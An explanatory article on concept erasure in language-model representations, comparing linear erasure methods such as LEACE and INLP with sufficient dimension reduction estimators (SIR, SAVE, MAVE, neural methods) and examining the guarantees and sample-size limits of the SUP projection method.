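# Sufficient dimension reduction as a guarantee of concept erasure in language models

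## What does it mean for a representation to have lost a concept?

Concept erasure means editing the vectors inside a machine-learning model so that nobody can recover a chosen property, such as a writer's gender, from them. Sufficient dimension reduction is an older family of statistical methods for finding the few directions in a vector that hold everything in it that helps to predict some variable. Since 2024 researchers have combined the two by finding those directions for a concept and projecting them out. What remains should be statistically independent of the concept, so that no classifier of any kind can recover it. This is a much stronger guarantee than most earlier work on erasure offered. Researchers use three standards of success, which are easy to confuse.

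### Representations, concepts and probes

A language model processes text in stages called layers. Each layer computes a vector of p numbers for every word or word fragment, and the next layer works from those vectors. In the base version of BERT, a 2018 model used in much of this research, p is 768. The vector at one layer is the text's representation, X. Training sets the numbers, and nobody assigns them individual meanings. Any information they encode about gender or grammar is there because it helped the model with its task or was correlated with something that did.

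A concept, Z, is a property for which someone has supplied labels. A common test set consists of short biographies, each labeled with the subject's gender and profession. Labels are always cruder than the property they describe. Gender has two values in that data, and some studies of tweets use a dialect category as a proxy for the author's race. Erasing a concept means removing information about its labels from the representation, and the guarantees apply only to those labels.

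A probe is a classifier that a researcher trains to predict Z from X. As Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers*, the probe is separate from the model. The researcher freezes the model, collects its vectors for a labelled set of texts, and trains the probe on them. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the p numbers and adds a constant. A nonlinear probe, typically a small neural network, can also use squares, products and thresholds. Belinkov gives reasons to doubt the common assumption that a high score proves the property is in the representation and a low score proves it is absent. For example, a flexible probe can reach a high score by memorising its training data. Even without memorisation, a high score doesn't show that the model uses the property.

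Reasons to erase a concept include fairness, interpretability and privacy. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, were concerned with automated credit ratings, insurance rates and hiring, where a decision should not depend on race or gender even though text reveals both. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, describe how interpretability researchers remove a concept from a model's internal vectors and infer from the change in its behaviour how much the model relied on that concept. Hospitals that share vectors instead of X-ray images would like those vectors to support one diagnosis and reveal nothing else about the patient.

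### One probe fails

The simplest test of erasure is to train a probe on the edited vectors and check whether it does better than guessing. Elazar and Goldberg showed that vectors can pass this test and still contain the concept. They trained a network to predict the sentiment of tweets, together with an adversary, a second classifier that predicted the race label from the network's vectors. Each training step adjusted the network to raise the adversary's error. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, where random guessing gets 50%. They then froze the network and trained a new classifier with the same architecture as the adversary on the same vectors. Its accuracy was 56.0%, and it rose to 59.7% on tweets that had not been used in the adversarial training. The same gap appeared in all four pairings of task and attribute that they tried. Larger adversaries and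 groups of adversaries narrowed it, but none removed all the demographic information.

So the adversary's failure was specific to one set of weights at one moment in training. A probe can also mislead in the opposite direction. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) considers an ideal case, in which the representation splits cleanly into concept features and task features, and the concept features alone separate the classes perfectly. Even if the task features correlate with the concept only on the examples nearest the boundary, a probe that maximises its margin will put weight on them too, because doing so widens the margin. Using that probe to locate and remove the concept will therefore also alter the task features.

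### No linear probe can succeed

A better standard quantifies over a whole class of probes. Linear erasure is a change to the representation after which no linear probe beats a constant guess, meaning a prediction that ignores X altogether. Belrose and colleagues found the exact condition for it. Score the probe by any convex loss, such as the cross-entropy that most classifiers minimise in training. Then no linear probe has a lower expected loss than the best constant if and only if

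E[X | Z = z] = E[X] for every concept value z.

The average representation must be the same for every value of the concept. Equivalently, every coordinate of X must have zero covariance with the concept labels.

If all the class averages coincide, no linear probe can beat a constant guess. Because the loss is convex, replacing a probe's outputs within each class by their mean does not increase the expected loss. The probe is linear, so that mean is its output at the class average, which is now the same for every class. A constant guess therefore does at least as well as the probe. Conversely, suppose a constant guess is optimal under cross-entropy. Then the derivatives of the expected loss with respect to the weights are zero when the weights are zero, which forces the class averages to be equal.

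Linear erasure is therefore a matter of making averages meet. The LEACE method does this with the smallest possible edit, in the least-squares sense, of any map that multiplies X by a matrix and adds a constant:

r(x) = x − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ).

μ is the mean of X, Σ is its covariance matrix, and P projects onto the directions in which the rescaled vector Σ^(−1/2)X covaries with Z. If Σ has no inverse, a pseudoinverse is used instead. The formula rescales the data so that every direction has equal variance, isolates the component that covaries with the concept, undoes the rescaling and subtracts the result. For a concept with two values, it removes one direction.

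Two earlier methods have the same goal but train probes to reach it. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear classifier for the concept, projects the vectors onto the classifier's nullspace (the vectors to which its weights give a score of zero), and repeats with a new classifier on the result until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common class. This can remove far more than necessary. When Belrose and colleagues applied INLP to part-of-speech tags in BERT, 20 rounds removed 360 dimensions, and a linear probe still did better than guessing the most common tag. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, one fewer than the number of tags.

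*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton et al., 2022) explains why INLP is wasteful in the case of linear regression. Erasing the concept requires removing the direction of the covariance between the representation and the target, but INLP removes the direction of the best-fitting regressor, and the two generally differ. The paper's method, R-LACE, fixes the number of directions to remove in advance and treats erasure as a game in which a linear predictor minimises its loss while a projection of the chosen rank maximises it. Projections of fixed rank form a non-convex set, so R-LACE searches a convex relaxation of that set by alternating gradient steps. It came close to complete linear erasure of gender in BERT, though LEACE achieved this about a hundred times faster.

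In practice, these averages are sample averages, so the LEACE guarantee holds on the data used to fit it and does not automatically carry over to new data, as He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. On new data, the squared gap that remains between the class averages, in rescaled coordinates, is of the order of p/n, where p is the number of dimensions and n is the number of fitting examples. With 768 dimensions and a few thousand labelled texts, that gap is not negligible.

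### Equal averages, different spreads

Even with unlimited data, classes with equal averages can have very different distributions. Suppose a representation is a single number and there are two equally common classes. In class A the number follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, N(0,1), and in class B it follows N(0,9), which has the same mean but three times the standard deviation. Because the means are equal, linear erasure already holds and LEACE would change nothing. A perfectly fitted logistic-regression probe outputs 50% for every input.

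Yet a value of 5 almost certainly comes from class B. The two densities cross where x²/2 − x²/18 = ln 3, which gives |x| ≈ 1.57. The most accurate rule assigns x to B when |x| exceeds that value and to A otherwise. It is right for about 88% of class A and 60% of class B, or 74% overall. A probe that can square its input can find this rule.

In the same example, a probe that guesses B only when x itself, not |x|, exceeds 1.57 is a linear classifier in the usual sense, and it is right 62% of the time. This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns convex losses, because accuracy is not a convex loss. But the original definition of guarding, in *Null It Out*, compares a probe's accuracy with that of a majority guess, and this representation fails that definition. "Chance-level linear accuracy" in one paper and proven linear erasure in another are therefore not always the same property.

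In a real representation, classes can also differ in how coordinates vary together or in the shape of the cloud of points, and nonlinear probes do recover concepts from language-model vectors after linear erasure. The model's own later computation is nonlinear too. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) gives an example with four clusters of points, one in each quadrant of a plane, where diagonally opposite clusters share a concept value. The averages for the two values are then equal, and linear probes fail to recover the concept. The output of a four-way classifier that reports the quadrant, however, determines the concept completely. The classifier's scores are linear in X and harmless by themselves, but picking the largest is a nonlinear step that exposes the concept.

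### Independence, and why a certificate

Two variables are independent if learning one leaves the probabilities of the other where they were. Roll a red die and a blue die: a six on the red one leaves the chance of a six on the blue one at one in six. For erasure the requirement is

P(Z = z | X = x) = P(Z = z) for every x and z,

or, read the other way round, that X has the same distribution for every concept value. The whole distribution has to match, and the average is only one feature of it. The two normal classes fail badly, since learning that x = 4 raises the probability of class B from 50% to more than 99%.

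Full erasure means that the changed representation and the concept are independent in this sense, or equivalently that their mutual information is zero. This standard is attractive because of the data processing inequality, by which no computation on X alone can produce information about Z that X lacks. No later layer or probe can therefore recover the concept from a fully erased representation. As Ravfogel and colleagues note, the inequality does not in general carry over to linear erasure, and the four clusters are one case where it does not.

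No number of failed probes can establish that a representation is independent of a concept. Belrose and colleagues mention the extreme case of a representation that holds the concept in encrypted form. Every practical probe would fail, even though the information would still be there. Information that nobody can extract arguably does no harm, but a company that releases a set of vectors cannot control who attacks them, with what methods, or when.

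This is the argument for a certificate, a statement with explicit assumptions and an error rate that a representation no longer carries the concept. A certificate can be wrong, but researchers can test its assumptions. The field has mostly lacked such certificates. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) describes the usual choice as one between linear methods with proofs that cover only linear probes, and nonlinear methods that do better in experiments but leave it unclear whether the attribute is "removed or merely harder to recover". A linear projection with a proof of full erasure would remove the need to choose, which explains the interest in sufficient dimension reduction.

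### Conditional independence

Sufficient dimension reduction uses conditional independence, which is easy to confuse with independence. X and Z are conditionally independent given a third variable W if they are independent among cases that share the same value of W.

He and colleagues studied 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand, labeled for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and for the presence of a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat it. A tube appears in 1,253 of the 3,196 images that show a pneumothorax, or 39%, and in about 1% of the rest. Suppose a vector recorded only the diagnosis. It would be identical for all patients with the same diagnosis, so the vector and the tube would be independent given the diagnosis. They would still be dependent overall, because someone who saw only the vector could revise the estimated probability that a patient has a tube from 7%,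 the overall rate, to either 39% or about 1%.

Conversely, X can be independent of Z on its own but depend on Z once W is known. If W and Z are two fair coin tosses and X records only whether they differ, X alone gives no information about Z, but X and W together determine it. Neither relation therefore implies the other. Something similar happens with linear erasure in practice. Ravfogel and colleagues warn in *Null It Out* that gender can be guarded across a whole set of biographies while a probe still recovers it among the nurses. To address this, they trained each round's classifier on the members of a single profession.

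Sufficient dimension reduction looks for directions B such that, once the projection B'X is known, the rest of the representation X adds nothing about the concept Z. The rest of X is then independent of Z conditional on B'X. Full erasure removes B'X, so it needs what remains of X to be independent of Z without that conditioning.

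## How does sufficient dimension reduction find the directions that carry a concept?

Statisticians developed sufficient dimension reduction for regressions with too many predictors to plot or model directly. The method looks for a few weighted sums of the predictors that can replace all of them without any loss in predicting the outcome. In concept erasure, the predictors are the components of the representation X, and the outcome is the concept Z. Estimators differ mainly in what they assume about the distribution of X, and those that assume less generally need more data and computing.

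### Sufficient and central subspaces

Let B be a matrix with p rows and d columns, so that B'X is a list of d weighted sums of the coordinates of X. The columns of B span a sufficient subspace if Z is independent of X given B'X, which is the same as

P(Z = z | X) = P(Z = z | B'X) for every z.

Only the span of B's columns matters. For example, replacing two columns by their sum and their difference changes the weighted sums but not the information in them. A sufficient subspace always exists, because the whole p-dimensional space is one. Adding directions to a sufficient subspace keeps it sufficient, so the useful target is the smallest one. Yin and Li (2011), in *Sufficient Dimension Reduction Based on an Ensemble of Minimum Average Variance Estimators*, define the central subspace as the intersection of all sufficient subspaces, provided that the intersection is itself sufficient. It can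 fail to be sufficient when two coordinates of X are exact copies of each other, because either one may be sufficient alone, and the intersection then contains no direction.

Scrucca (2015), in *Model-based SIR for dimension reduction*, gives a small example. X has four independent coordinates, each with a standard normal distribution, and

Z = X₁ + X₂².

Suppose Z is a score for how formal a text is, and it depends on the coordinates X₁ and X₂ but not on X₃ or X₄. The plane of X₁ and X₂ is sufficient, and so is any larger subspace that contains it, but X₁ alone is not. The central subspace is therefore the plane, and d is 2. Now suppose we record only whether the score exceeds 1. The concept then has two values, but predicting it still takes both X₁ and X₂, so the number of labels does not determine how many directions carry a concept.

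### Sliced inverse regression

Estimating P(Z | X) directly in 768 dimensions is very hard without strong assumptions, because almost no text has close neighbours. Sliced inverse regression (SIR), which Li introduced in *Slicing Regression* (1991), avoids this problem by reversing the regression. It estimates how the average of X varies with Z, which takes only a separate one-dimensional regression for each coordinate of X.

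1. Whiten the vectors. Compute V = Σ^(−1/2)(X − μ), the same rescaling that LEACE uses. It also leaves no two coordinates correlated.
2. Slice the data by Z. For a numerical concept, cut its range into intervals with about the same number of texts in each. A categorical concept needs no cutting, as the tutorial *Sufficient Dimension Reduction for High-Dimensional Regression and Low-Dimensional Embedding* (2021) notes, since its categories already are slices.
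3. Average V within each slice. Call the average m_k and the slice's share of the data π_k.
4. Form the matrix M = Σ_k π_k m_k m_k' and take the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue is the variance of the slice averages along its eigenvector, so an eigenvalue of zero means that the slices have the same average in that direction.
5. Multiply each of these eigenvectors by Σ^(−1/2) to turn it into a direction in the original coordinates.

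A two-class example can be worked by hand. The classes are equally common, with averages (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Within each class, both coordinates have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5. Only the first coordinate differs between the classes on average, but the second also matters because it is correlated with the first. The overall covariance matrix Σ adds the spread between the classes to the spread within them, so its rows are (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 1).

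The overall mean is zero, and the whitened class averages are Σ^(−1/2)(1, 0)' and its negative. They lie on one line through the origin, so M has a single nonzero eigenvalue, and its eigenvector points along that line. Step 5 multiplies by Σ^(−1/2) again, which gives Σ^(−1)(1, 0)'. This is proportional to (2, −1), so SIR returns the weighted sum 2X₁ − X₂.

If X is normally distributed within each class, this answer is exactly right. The logarithm of the ratio of the two class densities is (8X₁ − 4X₂)/3, so the probability of each class depends on X only through 2X₁ − X₂. X₂ has the same mean in both classes, but its noise is correlated with the noise in X₁, so subtracting half of X₂ from X₁ cancels some of that noise. The eigenvalue is 4/7, so the difference between the class means accounts for about 57% of the variance of 2X₁ − X₂.

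This weighted sum is Fisher's linear discriminant, which Cook's *Fisher Lecture* (2007) uses as an example of a sufficient reduction. *Principal Fitted Components for Dimension Reduction in Regression* (Cook and Forzani, 2008) covers the general case, in which the classes are normally distributed and share a within-class covariance matrix Δ. The central subspace is Δ^(−1) times the span of the differences between the class averages and the overall average. *A convex formulation for high-dimensional sparse sliced inverse regression* (2018) notes that SIR is the maximum-likelihood estimator in this model.

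For a categorical concept, the whitened class averages span the same space that LEACE, a linear erasure method, removes in whitened coordinates. SIR uses only information about the concept that LEACE already uses, so sufficient dimension reduction needs other estimators to go beyond linear erasure.

### The linearity condition

The two-class case worked because of the normal model. For other distributions SIR needs the linearity condition, which requires E[X | B'X] to be a linear function of B'X when B spans the central subspace. The reason takes two lines of algebra. Shift X so that its mean is zero. Then

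E[X | Z] = E[ E[X | B'X, Z] | Z ] = E[ E[X | B'X] | Z ].

The second equality uses sufficiency, which means that Z adds nothing about X once B'X is known. If the inner expectation is linear in B'X, it must equal ΣB(B'ΣB)^(−1)B'X. Every class average is then Σ times a vector in the span of B, so multiplying it by Σ^(−1) gives a vector in that span. *Dimension reduction for nonelliptically distributed predictors* (2009) explains that SIR relies on this fact. Every direction SIR finds therefore lies in the central subspace, but SIR may not find the whole subspace.

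Without the condition, SIR can return a wrong direction however much data it has. For example, let X₁ be standard normal, let X₂ = X₁² − 1 plus independent noise of variance 1, and let the concept be present whenever X₁ exceeds 1. The concept depends only on X₁, so the correct direction is (1, 0). But because of the curved relation between the coordinates, texts with a large X₁ also tend to have a large X₂, and both coordinates average 1.53 within the concept class. The coordinates are uncorrelated and have overall variances of 1 and 3, so SIR returns the direction (3, 1), which is 18 degrees from the correct one.

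The condition concerns only the distribution of X, not its relation to Z. It holds for every B if X has an elliptical distribution, meaning that its density is constant on ellipsoids around a centre, as with the multivariate normal. Statisticians tend to regard the condition as mild, and Scrucca cites two reasons. The first is that most low-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data look close to normal. The second is that the condition has to hold only for the directions in the central subspace. The two-class example illustrates the second reason, because a mixture of two separated normal clouds is not elliptical, but E[X | 2X₁ − X₂] is still exactly linear in 2X₁ − X₂. The first reason is weaker for erasure because it covers typical directions, and a direction that separates men's biographies from women's may not be typical.

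### What class averages leave out

Even when the linearity condition holds, SIR can miss part of the central subspace. The K class averages, weighted by the class shares, sum to zero, so they span at most K − 1 dimensions. The same limit applies to LEACE. For a binary concept, SIR finds at most one direction, as *A Two-Stage Dimension Reduction Method for Induced Responses and Its Applications* (2012) notes, even if the central subspace has ten dimensions.

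SIR may not find even one direction, because it relies on differences between averages and symmetric dependence produces none. Suppose Z = X₁² plus noise. For any value of Z, positive and negative values of X₁ are equally likely, so X₁ averages zero in every slice. SIR misses X₂ in the four-dimensional example for the same reason, though it recovers X₁. Scrucca also simulated a purely symmetric curve with 200 observations in five dimensions and little noise. The direction SIR found was 88 degrees from the true one, almost perpendicular.

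To fix this, he fits a mixture of normal distributions within each slice and uses the averages of the mixture's components in place of a single slice average. A slice with two clumps, one at high and one at low values of X₁, then contributes two different averages. In the simulation, this reduced the error from 88 degrees to 4.9. The method also raises the limit on the number of directions from K − 1 to one less than the total number of components.

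### Adding second moments

The more common remedy is to compare the spreads of the classes as well as their averages. Sliced average variance estimation (SAVE), which Cook and Weisberg proposed in 1991, replaces the matrix M with

M_SAVE = Σ_k π_k (I − Var(V | Z = k))².

The whitened vector has variance I overall, so a direction contributes to the sum if some class has a different variance along it. A direction along which the class averages differ also contributes, because part of the total variance then lies between the classes, leaving less variance within them.

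In the earlier example of two equally common classes that follow N(0, 1) and N(0, 9), the overall variance is 5, so the whitened class variances are 0.2 and 1.8. SIR's eigenvalue is zero, but SAVE's is (0.8² + 0.8²)/2 = 0.64, so SAVE finds the direction.

Directional regression, which Li and Wang introduced in 2007, compares pairs of texts. For two independent texts with whitened vectors V and V*, the expected value of (V − V*)(V − V*)' is 2I. The method measures how far this expectation is from 2I given the concept labels of both texts. The expectation changes if the average or spread of the vectors differs between labels. In Scrucca's simulations of a symmetric curve, directional regression was about as accurate as SAVE.

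Both methods need constant variance as well as linearity, as *Adjusting inverse regression for predictors with clustered distribution* (2023) sets out. Constant variance means that Var(X | B'X) is the same matrix for every value of B'X. Let P be the projection onto the central subspace in whitened coordinates. Under both conditions, the variance of V within a class is the sum of P Var(V | Z)P, which lies inside the subspace, and I − P, which lies outside it. Subtracting this sum from I leaves P(I − Var(V | Z))P, which lies entirely inside the subspace. If the variance outside the subspace depends on B'X, directions unrelated to the concept remain in the difference.

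Normal data satisfy the constant variance condition, but many elliptical distributions do not. In a multivariate t distribution, for example, a text that lies far from the center in one direction tends to lie far from it in the others too. With such a distribution, SIR would work, but SAVE could return spurious directions.

Second moments also take more data to estimate. For p = 768, SIR needs 768 averages per class, while SAVE needs a covariance matrix with 295,296 distinct entries. Some dependence appears in neither averages nor covariances. For example, suppose the data form tight clusters at the eight corners of a cube centred on the origin, and the concept is whether the number of negative coordinates is odd or even. The two classes have the same average and covariance matrix, so SIR, SAVE and directional regression find no directions, although a small neural network could learn the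 rule perfectly.

### Estimators without those conditions

The minimum average variance estimator (MAVE), which Xia and colleagues published in 2002, returns to predicting Z from X and uses the gradient of the conditional mean E[Z | X = x]. If this mean depends on x only through B'x, its gradient at every point lies in the span of B. In the four-dimensional example, the gradient is (1, 2X₂, 0, 0). It equals (1, 2, 0, 0) where X₂ = 1 and (1, −2, 0, 0) where X₂ = −1, and these two vectors span the correct plane. The symmetry that makes SIR fail is not a problem for MAVE, because MAVE does not have to average the gradients at different points together.

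MAVE estimates the gradients by fitting a linear regression around each data point, with nearby points given more weight and all the slopes required to lie in the span of the same B. It alternates between solving for the intercept and slope at each point with B fixed and solving for B with the intercepts and slopes fixed. Both steps are least-squares problems. According to Yin and Li, one advantage of MAVE is that it makes no strong assumptions about the distribution of X, although it does need the conditional mean to be smooth.

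MAVE recovers only directions that affect the conditional mean of Z, so it misses any direction that changes only the variance of a numerical Z. This doesn't matter for a binary concept, because the mean of a 0/1 label is the probability that it equals 1, which determines the whole conditional distribution. For a numerical concept or one with more than two categories, one can apply MAVE to many functions of Z and pool the directions. Yin and Li proved that a rich enough family of functions recovers the entire central subspace and that, with probability one, finitely many randomly drawn members suffice. For a categorical concept, the indicators of the categories are enough. *Ensemble Conditional Variance Estimator for Sufficient Dimension Reduction* (Fertl and Bura, 2021) describes csMAVE, the version that uses indicators of slices of Z, as the "gold standard" since 2008. Fertl and Bura's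 own method searches for directions along which Z varies as little as possible, which identifies the complement of the central subspace. It beat csMAVE in several of their simulations.

These local methods need neighbours, which become scarce as dimensions are added. In *FlowSDR*, Dong, Mcalinn and colleagues (2026) tested csMAVE on 2,000 simulated observations with two true directions, and measured the error as the sine of the largest angle between the true and estimated subspaces. The average error was 0.14 in 5 dimensions, 0.25 in 10 and 0.46 in 20. The last figure corresponds to about 27 degrees, and 20 dimensions is far fewer than the 768 of a small language model. For face images with 1,812 features each, they first kept only the 100 features most correlated with age, because MAVE and csMAVE are not designed to handle so many directly. This screening is dangerous for erasure because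 a feature can carry a concept without being correlated with it.

Kernel dimension reduction, from Fukumizu, Bach and Jordan in 2004, also drops the conditions on X. It computes the similarity of every pair of texts, once from their values of B'X and once from their concept labels, and stores the centred similarities in two n-by-n matrices, G_B and G_Z. It then chooses B to minimise

trace[ G_Z (G_B + nεI)^(−1) ],

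where ε is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. With a suitable kernel, this quantity estimates how much variation in Z remains unexplained once B'X is known, including variation in functions of Z other than its mean. The difficulty is the size of the matrices. With 20,000 texts each has 400 million entries, and the algorithm has to invert one at every step of the search. The search can also stop at a local optimum, which is equally true of MAVE. SIR and SAVE avoid that risk because an eigenvector problem has an exact solution.

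### Neural-network estimators

Several estimators published since 2024 replace the local regressions and large matrices with a neural network. *Belted and Ensembled Neural Network for Linear and Nonlinear Sufficient Dimension Reduction* (Tang and Li, 2024) uses a network whose first layer computes only d weighted sums of X. Wider nonlinear layers then predict the concept from those sums, with one output for each category. Because the later layers receive nothing else, the trained first layer's weights estimate B. Moving the narrow layer deeper gives a nonlinear reduction instead. Training needs no matrix inversion and scales to large data sets. The paper's theorem gives a convergence rate for the network's predictions, but not for the directions estimated by its first layer, and assumes that training reaches the global minimum of the loss.

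Theory about the subspace itself is more developed for the conditional mean. *Neural Networks Perform Sufficient Dimension Reduction* (2024) shows that networks can detect the directions that determine the mean, but leaves the general central subspace to future work. For a binary concept, the directions that determine the mean span the whole central subspace. Yang and Yang (2024), in *Golden Ratio-Based Sufficient Dimension Reduction*, propose a network method that also estimates the number of directions and requires less computation than earlier methods.

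*FlowSDR* fits B and a flexible model of the distribution of Z given B'X together by maximum likelihood. In the population, this is the same as maximising the mutual information between B'X and Z. In the 20-dimensional test where csMAVE's error was 0.46, FlowSDR's was 0.11. Tang and Li's network had an error of 0.81, even though the test model came from their own paper. In a harder test, where Z followed a mixture of two distributions, FlowSDR needed 10,000 observations to reach an error of 0.19, and the error of Tang and Li's network stayed above 0.99 at every sample size. These simulations all used numerical outcomes and at most 20 dimensions. The face images are closer in size to language-model vectors, but their true subspace is unknown, so Dong and colleagues could compare methods only by how well they predicted age. The network methods predicted age clearly better than csMAVE and differed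 little from each other.

*Sufficient Dimension Reduction via Generalized Stein's Lemma* (2026) trains a network to estimate the score of X, the gradient of the logarithm of its density. By the basic form of Stein's lemma, under mild regularity conditions, the average of g(Z) times the negative score equals the average gradient of E[g(Z) | X] for any function g(Z). That gradient lies in the central subspace, so the score can be used to find directions in it. If X is normal, the negative score is Σ^(−1)(X − μ), and the formula reduces to SIR. Learning the score therefore adapts SIR to the data's actual distribution, and replaces the linearity condition with the requirement that the network estimate the score accurately.

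### How many directions?

All these methods need a value for d. For SIR with a binary concept, d can only be zero or one, but SAVE produces p eigenvalues, and on real data none is exactly zero. *Inverse Moment Methods for Sufficient Forecasting using High-Dimensional Predictors* (2017) lists the usual ways to choose d, including sequential tests, permutation tests, cross-validation and information criteria.

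The ladle estimator, from Luo and Li (2016), in *Combining eigenvalues and variation of eigenvectors for order determination*, combines two kinds of evidence. For each candidate k it computes g(k), the size of the largest eigenvalue that keeping k directions would leave out, divided by one plus the sum of the eigenvalues. It also computes f(k), which measures how unstable the first k eigenvectors are. To obtain f(k), draw new samples from the data with replacement, recompute the eigenvectors each time, and average

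1 − |det(B_k' B_k*)|,

where B_k holds the original k eigenvectors and B_k* the recomputed ones. The expression is 0 if the two sets span the same subspace and close to 1 if a direction in one is nearly perpendicular to the other. The estimate of d is the k that minimises the sum of g(k) and a rescaled f(k).

If k is too small, g(k) is large because a substantial eigenvalue has been left out. f(k) is large when k is too large, because the surplus eigenvectors all have eigenvalues near zero and, as *Order Determination for Tensor-valued Observations Using Data Augmentation* (2022) explains, eigenvectors with nearly equal eigenvalues vary widely between resamples. The plot of f(k) + g(k) against k is shaped like a ladle. Scrucca's mixture method, applied to 400 draws from the four-dimensional example, gave eigenvalues of 0.85, 0.62, 0.11 and 0.03. There g(k) falls from 0.24 at k = 1 to 0.04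 at k = 2, while a third eigenvector would be unstable because the two remaining directions both carry nothing about the concept.

*Fréchet Sufficient Dimension Reduction for Random Objects* (2020) proves that its version of the estimate of d, the number of directions, is correct with a probability that approaches one as the sample grows. The proof gives no error rate for any particular sample size. For erasure, the two possible errors have very different consequences. If d is too large, the projection removes some harmless information, but if d is too small, a direction that carries the concept stays in the representation. The usual criteria for choosing d are based on how well the directions predict, and they can disagree. When Dong and colleagues tried 2, 4, 6 and 8 directions on the face images, their method had its smallest average error with 8 but its best likelihood with 4.

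### An error in the angle

Even with the correct d, the estimated directions differ from the true ones, and projecting out a slightly wrong direction leaves part of the right one behind. In a simple example, two equally common classes are normally distributed with variance 1 in every direction and no correlations, and their means are 4 standard deviations apart along a single direction. The best probe is right 97.7% of the time. Projecting out exactly that direction makes the two classes identical. Projecting out an estimate at an angle θ to it leaves the means 4 sin θ apart, and the best probe, which is linear here, has accuracy Φ(2 sin θ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Its accuracy is 57% when the estimate is off by 5 degrees and 70% when it is off by 15 degrees.

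The angle depends mostly on p/n, the number of dimensions per labelled text. *On consistency and sparsity for sliced inverse regression in high dimensions* (2015) shows that when p grows along with n, the directions SIR estimates converge to the true ones only if p/n goes to zero. Principal component analysis is known to break down in a similar way. In the two-class example, sin²θ is roughly 1.25 p/n, so the squared gap between the class averages is of the order of p/n, as it is for LEACE on new data.

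For p = 768 and 5,000 labelled texts, the angle is about 26 degrees, and a probe trained on plenty of fresh data would reach about 81% accuracy. With 50,000 texts, the angle is 8 degrees and the accuracy 61%. With 500,000 texts, the angle is still 2.5 degrees and the accuracy between 53% and 54%.

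## How has it been used to erase concepts, and with what results?

Two methods from a group at the University of Alberta use sufficient dimension reduction to remove concepts from vectors. Sufficient Universal Projection (SUP) came out in 2024 and was tested on word vectors and BERT. Sequential Fair Projection (SFP) followed in 2025 and was tested on tabular data.

The idea is a little older. In *Learning Fair Representations for Kernel Models*, Tan, Fredrikson and colleagues (2019) ran a dimension-reduction method with a protected attribute in place of the outcome, and kept what was left after removing the directions it found. They worked with kernel models on data such as census and criminal-justice records. They proved only that if X has an elliptical distribution, the kept part is uncorrelated with the attribute. Independence follows only if the two are jointly normal, which is impossible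 when the attribute is binary. SUP keeps the directions at right angles to the removed ones, whereas Tan and colleagues kept directions that give weighted sums uncorrelated with those from the removed directions.

### How SUP works

Shi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing with Sufficient Projection*, begin with an assumption they call weak linearity:

Z = f(β₁'X, …, β_q'X, ε).

Here f can be any function, and ε is random noise. Shi and colleagues call this assumption weak linearity to contrast it with the stronger assumption, which they attribute to INLP, that Z itself is linear in X. If the noise is independent of X, weak linearity implies that the vectors β₁ to β_q span a sufficient subspace. The whole space is always sufficient, so the assumption is informative only when q is much smaller than p. Shi and colleagues concede that q directions may not capture everything in real data,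 but they consider the model safe to use because those directions capture most of it.

The algorithm has five steps.

1. Collect the vectors and their concept labels.
2. If the concept is categorical, train a logistic classifier on them and replace each label with the classifier's predicted probabilities, one per category. These are the soft labels. A numerical concept skips this step.
3. Cut the range of each probability into 100 slices. Average the vectors in each slice, multiply the averages by Σ^(−1), and build the SIR matrix from the results.
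4. Add up the matrices for the different categories. This is pooled marginal slicing, a 1997 technique that avoids cutting all k probabilities jointly into 100^k cells.
5. Take the q leading eigenvectors ψ₁, …, ψ_q of the sum and multiply every representation by P = I − Σ_j ψ_jψ_j'.

Pooling also lets SUP handle several attributes at once. Shi and colleagues prove that a direction carrying one attribute always belongs to the central subspace of all the attributes together. That joint subspace can also contain directions that pooling misses. For example, if attribute A is a coin toss and attribute B differs from A exactly when X₁ is positive, neither attribute alone depends on X, but together they reveal the sign of X₁.

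The guarantee is Theorem 6.1. Let Q be the projection onto the removed directions. The theorem states that if Z is independent of X given QX, then the kept part (I − Q)X is "debiased", meaning that anything computed from it is independent of Z, which amounts to full erasure. The theorem also covers fairness in predicting a task label Y. It states that if Q_yX is sufficient for Y and the span of Q_y lies inside the span of Q, then predictions from the kept part are independent of Z among cases with the same true Y. Shi and colleagues note that real data usually violate this extra condition. The condition is also undesirable because it requires the projection to remove every direction on which the task depends.

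### What the soft labels do

Shi and colleagues stress that SUP puts no constraint on the function f. Step 2 brings one in. For a binary concept, the logistic classifier's probability is

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−w'X − b)),

which depends on X only through the single score w'X. Slicing on s is therefore the same as slicing on w'X, and the other category's probability, 1 − s, gives the same slices in reverse order. The line through w is a sufficient subspace for s, whatever the distribution of X. Under the linearity condition, SIR returns exactly that line. The 100 slices then recover the weights that the classifier had already learned, and projecting them out is what INLP does in its first round.

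The step has a precedent in *Probability-enhanced sufficient dimension reduction for binary classification* (2014), which slices on the class probability P(Z = 1 | X) to avoid SIR's limit of one direction for a binary label. The paper proves that this probability has the same central subspace as the label. This holds because one can generate the label by drawing a uniform random number and setting Z to 1 whenever the number is below the probability, so X affects the label only through the probability. *Probability-enhanced effective dimension reduction for classifying sparse functional data* (Yao, Wu and Zou, 2016) extends the result to data made up of curves.

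But these results concern the true probability, which the 2014 paper acknowledges is generally unavailable. A logistic classifier can output that probability only if the log odds of the concept are linear in X. In that case the central subspace is a single line, so the extra slices can't reveal any more relevant directions. If the log odds aren't linear, the soft label and the concept can have different central subspaces. SUP estimates the soft label's, which is sufficient for the classifier's output but not necessarily for the concept.

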